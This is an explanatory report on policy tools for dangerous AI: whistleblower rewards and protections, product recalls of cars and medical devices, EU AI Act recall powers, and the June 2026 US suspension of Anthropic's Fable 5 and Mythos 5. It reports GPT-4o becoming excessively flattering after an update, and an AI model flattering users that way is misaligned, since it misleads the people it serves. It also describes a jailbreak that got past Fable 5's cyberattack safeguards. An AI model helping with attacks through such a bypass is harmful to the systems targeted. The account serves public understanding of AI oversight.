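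The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Charles Grassley and others introduced in May 2025, would cover more people and more dangers. It would protect workers who report a violation of federal law or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could complain to the Department of Labor, go to court if the department took too long, and recover double their lost pay. Congress has also considered a version in its annual defence bill. Grassley led the 1986 changes that strengthened awards under the False Claims Act, but the AI bill includes no awards. The EU's AI Act likewise relies on a general directive that bans retaliation without requiring rewards.

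The False Claims Act already offers double back pay and reinstatement to workers who suffer retaliation for trying to stop fraud against the government. Brook Jackson's case shows the limits of this protection. She worked for about two weeks at Ventavia, which ran some of the trial sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. Jackson told supervisors and then the FDA that the sites were breaking trial rules, and Ventavia fired her the day she contacted the agency. The trial judge rejected her retaliation claim because she had not adequately alleged that she did anything the Act protects or that Ventavia knew she had. Willett (2026), writing for the Fifth Circuit, upheld that decision in November. An AI engineer who complains about unsafe testing without connecting it to a government payment could have the same difficulty.

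### What happened to past whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) looked at how people fared after reporting wrongdoing. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Many results are given as ranges because some facts were missing. Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and between 20 and 30 per cent were unjustly dismissed. Reporting damaged the careers of 43 to 57 per cent but helped those of 17 to 30 per cent.

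These rates may not apply to an ordinary AI employee. The sample contains only people who became well known and whose reports had some effect, and retaliation may have helped make them famous. A fifth of the cases come from intelligence work, where leaking secrets can lead to prison. The sample probably leaves out people who reported quietly and kept their jobs, but also people who lost their jobs after reports that nobody believed.

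At least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, while only 27 per cent seemed to have a financial one. Only four people used a legal procedure that could have paid them, so this doesn't show that rewards are useless. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments which found that rewards make people more likely to report, but found mixed evidence on whether money weakens their moral reasons for doing so.

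### An insider's decision in numbers

The engineer who knows about the missing test results can estimate whether a suit is worth the risk. Let *p* be the chance of success, *s* the relator's share, *R* the amount recovered, *f* the fraction of the award that goes to the relator's own lawyer, *r* the interest rate and *t* the number of years until payment. The expected award in today's money is

*p · s · R · (1 − f) / (1 + r)ᵗ*.

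The table uses invented but plausible numbers, with a recovery of $60 million, a lawyer's fee of 40 per cent of the award, and interest at 5 per cent. The engineer doesn't know in advance whether the government will join the suit, and so has to consider both possibilities.

| | Government joins | Government declines |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this happening | 25% | 75% |
| Chance of success if it does | 90% | 10% |
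| Relator's award | $12 million (20%) | $16.5 million (27.5%) |
| Award after the lawyer's share | $7.2 million | $9.9 million |
| Years until payment | 4 | 10 |
| Value today if the suit succeeds | $5.9 million | $6.1 million |
| Value after allowing for both chances | $1.3 million | $0.5 million |

The suit is worth about $1.8 million to the engineer on average, but suing might end the engineer's career at leading AI companies. If losing that career would cost $4 million and the chance of losing it is 50 per cent, near the middle of the range for career damage in the study of past whistleblowers, the expected cost is $2 million. The engineer would then lose about $200,000 on average by suing. There is also a 70 per cent chance of getting no award, so someone with a mortgage might reasonably stay quiet even if the average were somewhat positive.

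The engineer would break even only if the recovery reached about $67 million. A legislature could raise penalties or the relator's share, or it could make retaliation less likely. If good protection cut the chance of a ruined career from 50 to 25 per cent, the expected cost would fall to $1 million, and the original award would more than cover it. Protection also helps people who care more about stopping the danger than about the money.

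The same engineer would have nothing to gain financially if the company sold the assistant only to private customers. A 30 per cent share of one SB 53 penalty would be at most $300,000. Even if that were certain and paid immediately, it would cover less than a sixth of the expected loss.

### Whether to pay for reports of AI safety violations

Congress could fill this gap by fining AI developers for safety violations and giving informants a share. It could let informants sue, as relators do, or have them send tips to an agency that decides whether to bring a case. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, takes the second approach and pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of large penalties. Beri and Baker recommend a similar office for AI, possibly with higher percentages because AI workers may be giving up very lucrative careers.

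Rewards for private suits can attract people who have found a technical violation but no real harm. American patent law used to let anyone sue a company that falsely marked its products as patented, and keep half the fine. In 2009, a court ruled that the fine of up to $500 applied to each article, and people began searching shops for products with expired patent numbers. They filed hundreds of suits before Congress ended the practice in 2011. An AI law that fined developers for every error in a safety report could have the same result.

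AI now makes this kind of search much easier. Law360's *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* reports that relators are using AI to look for fraud in public data, and that experts expect some of the resulting accusations to be false. But according to the TAF Coalition, the Justice Department has invited more suits based on sophisticated data analysis, so it evidently thinks some of them are useful. The same tools could help outsiders compare a developer's published safety results with how its model behaves.

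Sending tips to an agency spares companies from defending weak suits, but agency staff still have to read the tips. The SEC received about 24,980 in its 2024 fiscal year and paid awards to 47 people. With a team of 30 to 50 employees, that is 500 to 830 tips per person. An urgent warning about an AI model could easily go unread in a queue that long. Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little harm to compliance as long as they rarely lead to penalties, but that depends on having enough staff to tell false tips from true ones.

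A reward can also tempt an insider to wait before filing, which prolongs the harm. Suppose the company bills the veterans' department $1 million a month for a worthless assistant that gives patients dangerous answers. Each month adds $3 million to the damages after tripling, and $600,000 to a 20 per cent award. If the award already stands at $12 million, the insider gains on average by waiting another month as long as the chance that somebody else will file first is below about 5 per cent.

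An AI scheme could avoid this by basing the award on a penalty that does not grow with time, and by reducing the award for unreasonable delay, as the SEC can. It should also let employees warn the company first without losing their place in line for an award. The SEC gives them 120 days after an internal report to report to the agency. If the model is hosted, the company may be able to fix the problem within hours of the warning. A False Claims Act suit, by contrast, only recovers money, and the relator cannot use it to have the product changed.

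Opponents of qui tam suits also worry that private people will decide how to enforce public law. A relator might sue a company that an agency had good reason to leave alone, or get a ruling that damages a later, better case. The government's power to dismiss suits limits this danger. In *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the government can join a suit late and have it dismissed over the relator's objection, and that courts should nearly always grant the dismissal. Claims Journal's *Ex-DOJ Official Sees More False Claims Act Cases Getting Tossed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department has encouraged its lawyers to use this power more often.

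The government used this power against Jackson, who had also sued as a relator. She alleged that Pfizer had given the FDA manipulated trial data and then relied on that data to sell vaccines to the government. The government first declined to join the suit and later asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that it had no merit, conflicted with public health policy and would burden the agencies with demands for evidence. In November 2026, nearly six years after Jackson had filed, the Fifth Circuit agreed that the trial judge could dismiss the suit. No court held a trial on whether the data were false.

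The government may well have been right about the vaccine, but the same power would be worrying in a suit against an AI developer that the armed forces depended on. The officials deciding whether to continue the case would work for the government, which would also be the developer's customer. A tip programme would give them even more control, since they could ignore the tip. Congress could require an agency to decide on a serious tip within, say, 90 days, and let the informant sue if it missed the deadline. But that would again put a private person in charge of enforcing federal law, and the developer could raise the constitutional objections still pending in *Zafirov*.

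## Powers to recall a deployed system

A recall can get a dangerous product repaired or taken out of use, which a qui tam suit cannot do. Many recalls are now software updates that arrive overnight, without the car going back to a dealer.

### From detection to a working remedy

Suppose the medicines assistant has been on sale for a year. Somebody has to notice the flaw and report it to the company or a regulator. Investigators then have to find out how often the dangerous answers occur and why. The company and the regulator settle on a remedy, the company carries it out, and somebody checks that the dangerous answers have stopped. The recall can fail at any of these steps. The company might never hear about the patient in hospital, or it might update every copy of the assistant with a fix that doesn't work.

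In the United States, a carmaker that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days and fix it for free. NHTSA can also investigate on its own initiative. If it finds a defect, it normally asks the manufacturer to recall the vehicles, and most manufacturers agree. If one refuses, NHTSA can order a recall after hearing from the company and the public, but the government may then have to prove the defect in court. Outsiders can only petition NHTSA to investigate.

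A recall counts as voluntary if the company files it without being ordered to, whether it found and fixed the fault within a week or gave in after a two-year investigation.

Besides repairing the medicines assistant or shutting it down, its maker could stop it from answering patients who take five or more drugs while engineers look for a repair. Such a restriction is often the quickest remedy, because the maker only needs to know which cases are dangerous, not why.

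### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set speed, but the driver has to watch the road. NHTSA began a preliminary investigation on 13 August 2021 (according to Teslarati), after several Teslas had crashed where emergency vehicles had stopped. The agency moved to a fuller engineering analysis in June 2022.

NHTSA's closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), covers 956 reported crashes. Investigators set aside about half, for example because Autopilot was off, another driver was at fault or there was too little data. In 211 of the other 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. At least 13 crashes were fatal and apparently involved misuse that Tesla could have foreseen. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot made drivers confident but did too little to keep them paying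 attention.

Owners' complaints to NHTSA covered only 12 of those 467 Autopilot crashes. News stories and the crash reports that companies must file under a standing order covered 421. American chatbot developers have no comparable federal duty to report ordinary injuries, so a regulator investigating the medicines assistant might have to rely on complaints.

NHTSA had investigated Tesla's Autopilot for 26 months when it took its concerns to the company on 16 October 2023. Eight weeks later, on 12 December, Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 vehicles. Drivers could use Autopilot throughout this time. Tesla said it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but wanted to resolve the investigation.

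The remedy was a software update. It made warnings larger on some models, monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and suspended Autopilot for a week if a driver repeatedly failed to pay attention. It also added a setting that turned Autopilot off completely, instead of partly, if the driver overrode the steering by accident. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that about 90 per cent of the cars had received the update by the first quarterly report and 98.8 per cent by the end of 2025.

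These figures don't show whether the update made drivers safer. On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened an inquiry into the fix. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. In a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), NHTSA said its tests with the cabin camera covered had found no difference in when the warnings began. Owners of cars already on the road had to turn on the new steering setting, and could turn it off again while driving.

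Whether twenty crashes mean the remedy failed depends on how far people drove with Autopilot on, so NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update. The agency does not appear to have published a conclusion.

If a remedy reaches a share *c* of products and prevents a share *e* of the harm from each, it prevents *c · e* of the total harm, assuming the products are equally risky. If a recall reaches 98.8 per cent of cars but prevents only 30 per cent of their crashes, total crashes fall by just under 30 per cent. If it reaches 70 per cent of cars and prevents 90 per cent of their crashes, the total falls by 63 per cent. Regulators publish *c* every quarter, but *e* matters just as much and is much harder to measure.

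An investigation can also end without a recall. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed an investigation of nearly 2.6 million Teslas whose owners could move them by phone. The agency knew of about 100 crashes but no injuries. Closing the investigation seems a sensible use of limited staff. But updates made outside a recall lack the public filing and progress reports that a recall requires. NHTSA asked Tesla why it had left two updates related to the Autopilot crashes out of its recall.

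### Waymo's recalls

Waymo owns all of its driverless robotaxis, so it can update or restrict the whole fleet without contacting other owners, much as the provider of a hosted model can.

Waymo's school-bus recall shows how quickly a deployed system can be fixed. According to Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software then treated some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, so they drove on while its lights were still flashing. Waymo dated the first known case to 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October. The whole fleet had a fix by 17 November, so no cars needed updating when Waymo's safety board decided on 2 December to hold a recall. The board had considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

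Waymo filed four more recalls in 2026. The details of the first two come from its own accounts in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Press reports cover the two from November.

| Recall | Vehicles | What triggered it | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses (December 2025) | 3,067 | Cars drove past stopped school buses from September 2025 | Updated the software from 5 to 17 November, before deciding on a recall |
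| Flooded roads (decided 24 April 2026) | 3,791 | An empty car slowed but did not stop for floodwater on 20 April | Restricted driving near flood risks the same day; still working on a final remedy when it filed |
| Freeway construction zones (decided 8 June 2026) | 3,871 | Six incidents in Phoenix in April, then seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May | Restricted freeway driving on 19 May; updated the software from 16 to 29 June |
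| Closed freeway lanes (filed 19 November 2026) | 4,488 | Eleven incidents from 1 October to 9 November | Stopped freeway driving; still had no permanent remedy on 30 November |
| Police directing traffic (filed 19 November 2026) | 4,488 | A collision after an officer directing a car was briefly hidden from view | Finished a software update on 6 November |

In most of these cases, the restriction or repair came before the formal recall. When a company controls every copy of its product, the law does little to speed up the response. It mainly requires the company to tell the public what went wrong, when it knew and what it changed.

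Some of the fixes did not last. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and about three months later its cars were again driving into closed lanes. The school-bus fix is also in doubt. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describes a new NHTSA inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix. These incidents show that Waymo's own testing missed situations its cars later encountered. The counts alone don't prove that the updates achieved nothing, because a larger fleet will have more incidents even if each car becomes safer.

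### California's freeway ban

California acted much faster than NHTSA had over Autopilot. Three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on 9 November 2026, and a day later another tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that a spokesperson called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety".

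The DMV imposed the ban by restricting the state permit Waymo needs to run driverless cars, not by ordering a recall. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, so any delay now costs Waymo money instead of leaving road workers at risk. Autopilot, by contrast, stayed in use during the delay. A permit requirement can therefore let a regulator act much faster after release, even against a danger it did not foresee when it granted the permit.

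The DMV's order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo filed the closed-lane recall eight days after the order. The recall was legally voluntary, but the DMV had already imposed the main restriction in one of Waymo's largest markets.

Removing a product can also make people less safe. Waymo says its cars are involved in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is also true on freeways, some passengers who switch to ordinary taxis will be in more danger. But an average over all driving is weak evidence of how safe the cars are around closed lanes, where people may be working on foot. The DMV banned the cars only from freeways, which let it deal with the risk in closed lanes while Waymo kept running on city streets.

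### Recalls of AI medical devices

Cars in the United States go on sale without government approval of their safety, but medical devices often need FDA clearance first. Most AI medical devices take the 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often without a new trial on patients.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025) examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, or 6.3 per cent, had been recalled, 182 times in total, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation, which tests how well a device works on patients or their data.

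Early recalls suggest that some of these faults were detectable before release. If a device misreads scans in its first months of ordinary use, a trial in a few hospitals might well have revealed the problem. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that light review lets through some defects that more testing would catch.

The study is weaker evidence that missing validation causes recalls. If 80 per cent of all AI devices lacked clinical validation and this made no difference to their safety, about 80 per cent of the recalled devices would lack it too. Publicly listed companies made just over half of the devices but accounted for more than 90 per cent of the recalls, possibly because their devices have more users who can discover faults. Newer devices also push up the share of recalls that came within a year, because a device authorised in early 2024 could only have had an early recall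 by the time of the study.

Some recalls also had little to do with AI, since the sample includes whole machines, such as scanners, and some recalls involved physical or biochemical hazards that an algorithm is unlikely to cause. A recall does not necessarily mean that a patient was harmed or that a hospital lost the device, because the FDA counts many corrections as recalls. The study cannot show whether requiring trials for every device would do more good than harm, because it did not measure what patients would lose by waiting.

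### The EU's powers over dangerous AI

The EU's AI Act gives national authorities two powers over AI systems and gives the European Commission a third over general-purpose models.

The broadest power to recall a deployed system is in Article 79 of the EU AI Act. An authority with sufficient reason to think that a system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall can mean getting the system back, taking it out of service or disabling it.

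The authority sets the company's deadline, which can be at most 15 working days from the order. The evaluation before the order has no fixed limit, so more than 15 working days can pass between discovering a danger and removing it. If the company does too little, the authority must restrict or remove the system in its own country and notify the other countries. The measure counts as justified if neither the Commission nor another national authority objects within three months, or within 30 days for a practice that the Act bans outright.

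Article 79 has applied since 2 August 2026, but an authority can use it only against a breach of a duty already in force. The duties for high-risk systems have been postponed, so for now it is mainly useful against banned practices and breaches of the Act's transparency rules. If the medicines assistant gave dangerous advice today without breaking those bans or rules, an authority would probably have to turn to the EU's medical-device law.

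Article 82 applies only to high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. This power matters because a company could follow every required step and still miss the danger to patients on six drugs. The authority can set a deadline by which the company must remove the risk, and the Commission then reviews whether the measure was justified. The Digital Omnibus postponed both the rules that define high-risk systems and the duties that apply to them, so Article 82 will probably have no practical use until December 2027 at the earliest.

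Article 93 covers general-purpose models, such as the one the medicines assistant runs on. The Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk to the EU as a whole, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This is formally a request, but a developer that ignores it can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first discuss the problem with the developer and make binding any promises the developer offers. Article 93 sets no deadline for the Commission to act.

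The Commission has been able to use Article 93 since August 2026, although developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. No authority appears to have announced an order under any of the three articles by early December 2026. The articles may still have had an effect, because a company might quietly change its system after a call from a regulator.

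### What it means to recall a model

A hosted model is the easiest kind to recall, because its provider can often go back to an earlier version. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April, and began a full return to the previous version the next day. The return took about 24 hours. Some testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its other tests and a trial with users looked good.

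OpenAI could move quickly because it had a recent version to go back to. Going back doesn't help if the earlier version has the same flaw or dangerous ability. The developer then has to retrain the model or filter its answers. Engineers usually can't find and delete the part of a model that produces a dangerous answer, the way they might correct a faulty line in ordinary software. Retraining can leave the ability available to anyone who words the question differently, and it can change the model's other behavior. Waymo's school-bus problem began with a software release, so a regulator should test a fix for new faults as well as the old one.

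A model built into other firms' products is harder to recall without doing damage. If the developer shuts down the model behind the medicines assistant, the assistant stops working too, perhaps while hospital staff are using it. If the developer replaces the model with a new version, the assistant's old safety tests may no longer apply. The developer knows which companies pay for access, but may not know what each one has built or who depends on it.

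Carmakers have had a similar problem with shared parts. NHTSA had to coordinate recalls by 19 manufacturers to replace about 67 million airbags made by one supplier, Takata. Software can be much quicker to replace than an airbag, but the companies that use it still need a warning and a safe alternative. A recall order for a shared model could first block the dangerous use and give those companies a short period to switch to another model before a complete shutdown. The order would also have to name any cloud companies that run the model for their own customers.

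With an open-weight model, a recall cannot reach the copies that people have already downloaded. A regulator could still order the developer to take down its download page, ask file-sharing sites to remove other copies, and forbid companies from offering the model as a service. These steps would make the model harder to find and might keep it out of most commercial products. The developer could also publish a safer version for careful users such as hospitals to install, but criminals would keep using the original.

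In August 2024, the AI company Runway removed its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used open-weight image generator, without explaining why. Users had already copied the model and soon reposted it on another page of the same website.

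## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their launch. No US law provides for recalling a general-purpose AI model, so the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the government had never used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

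### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, with filters that blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations, for defending software against attack.

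Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past some of its safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, told the company about it. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on Thursday 11 June during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

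None of these companies used a formal procedure. Amazon got action in about a day because its chief executive could speak to the Treasury Secretary, an advantage the Midas Project lacked when it complained about OpenAI.

The times below are Eastern and come from Axios, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, and Willison (2026), a programmer who was sending Fable 5 a test message about once a minute.

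| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June, early | Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model, by their account |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, by the account of a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter |
| 12 June, 9:59 pm | Willison lost access to Fable 5 |
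| 26 June | The department let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifted the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored access |

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, said that the government asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had heard nothing about a national security threat before the 90-minute deadline. Another source told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that nobody had objected. But Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

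### Why an order about foreigners affected everyone

The letter was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence to export a particular product. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose the requirement immediately, without consulting the public. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, often before publishing a broader rule. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that Nvidia received one as recently as 2025.

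Those letters usually concerned particular customers, but this one required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model to any other country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to the Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

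A foreign person here means, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. Export law treats giving such a person controlled technology inside the United States as an export to their home country, or a "deemed export". The order therefore covered a user in Berlin, an Indian student in Chicago and Anthropic's Canadian engineers. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

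Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted this result and used export law to get it. That seems likely, since officials had already asked Anthropic to withdraw the model altogether. But a company that did check its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans, including criminals. Export controls are therefore an unreliable way to recall a model that is dangerous no matter who uses it.

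### Whether export law reached this far

Lutnick's letter cited two legal provisions. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), one lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give that concern some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using the second provision to restrict every foreigner in every country.

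It is also unclear whether using a hosted model counts as an export, since the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

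The government could reply that foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives a reason to doubt that this would be enough. The rule on deemed exports does not cover object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make a chatbot's answer a deemed export.

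*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) was more sympathetic to the government and called its legal framework plausible on its face, but it appeared a day before Bloomberg published the letter. Rozenshtein distinguishes between controlling a model's weights, its answers and access to it. Export law applies most clearly to the weights, but only Anthropic's staff could reach them. An answer that helped somebody build a cyberweapon might also count as controlled technology. A ban on all foreign access is harder to defend because most answers are harmless, so the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous ones.

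The order therefore probably had a stronger legal basis when applied to foreign employees who handled the weights than when applied to the public. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" and might also conflict with the First Amendment.

### The evidence and Anthropic's answer

The letter did not explain the danger. On 12 June, Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, but the company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor, known software flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

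At the end of June, Anthropic added that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. Its first public statement had not mentioned this code. But every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, though outsiders with the report could check it using the same models. Katie Moussouris, a security expert Anthropic shared the report with, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

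Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Nolan cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used it, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

Officials may have had other reasons to distrust Anthropic. According to the Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. The additions included a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. This dispute was about who could use Mythos, so fixing Fable 5's safeguards would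 not have settled it.

The administration was also in a legal fight with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute. The government's motives are hard to judge because it published neither its evidence nor a standard it would apply to other companies.

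### What changed before access returned

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocked more of the harmless coding and debugging requests. Government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the testers thought the original safeguards were strong too, the reason the model had to stay offline for more than two weeks is less clear.

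Officials had given two conditions for ending the suspension, and Anthropic could do little about the second. Sacks said the government wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. Another official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

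Albergotti and Smith (2026) report in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that Mythos 5 returned first, on 26 June, to more than 100 US companies and agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June, he lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

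Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to its most capable new models, so officials could test them before broad release. An order against models already on sale therefore led to more review before release, without any new law.

Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, began drafting a common scale for judging jailbreaks. It would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily people can find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first measure. A government could use such a scale to set a threshold for withdrawing a model, though it should check the scores itself, since developers have a reason to rate their own failures as minor.

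### How the suspension worked as a recall

The public lost access to Fable 5 about a day after Jassy's warning, and Anthropic complied with the letter in less than five hours. By comparison, NHTSA investigated Tesla's Autopilot for more than two years before the company filed a recall.

Amodei argued Anthropic's case in several calls with officials, and the company could apply for a licence. But it had no written explanation to answer, and no independent person heard its arguments. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and were not legally required to.

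Customers had no chance to prepare. Legion LegalTech, a California legal software company whose Canadian developers relied on Anthropic's models, called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models for dangers. The order also took a useful tool from people trying to find and fix security flaws. Anthropic's other models stayed online, so many users could switch to the less capable Opus 4.8.

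Legion sued the government on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, and no published ruling appears to have decided whether they were lawful. Anthropic did not join the suit, although it had the most obvious grounds to sue. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company relied on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A long fight with the government could have damaged both.

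A court might also have refused to hear much of the case. In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that Congress had made the State Department's decisions under the main export control statute effectively unreviewable. That ruling does not bind the court in Washington, DC, where Legion sued. A judge there might still have considered whether the order violated the Constitution. Even then, the government could have shown the judge classified evidence without showing it to Legion, under *15 C.F.R. § 756.3*.

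### Acting quickly without acting arbitrarily

Officials had good reasons to hurry. Mythos could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks, and only safeguards stopped Fable 5 from doing the same for the public. The warning came from a major Anthropic investor, which had little reason to exaggerate. Officials could not know on that Friday how many people had found the jailbreak or what else it might allow. Unlike a suspension, a successful attack on a bank or power grid could not be undone. Publishing the evidence might also have helped attackers, though this was no reason to withhold it from Anthropic.

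These reasons justify a suspension of a few days better than one of 18 days. It should not have taken long to test whether other public models could do the same things, and if they could, keeping Fable 5 offline gave little protection. The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the government suspended Mythos 5, whose approved users already had a version with fewer safeguards.

Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe releases, but said this power should come from a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company's position predates the suspension. Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing two days before the order, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic also argued that withdrawing a model over any narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all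 new releases, because no developer knows how to prevent every jailbreak.

Congress could let the government suspend models quickly but add safeguards. For example, it could let an agency suspend a model for 72 hours, after which the agency could extend the suspension only if it had given the developer its evidence and persuaded a judge. Under that rule, the Commerce Department would have had to make its case by the evening of Monday 15 June.

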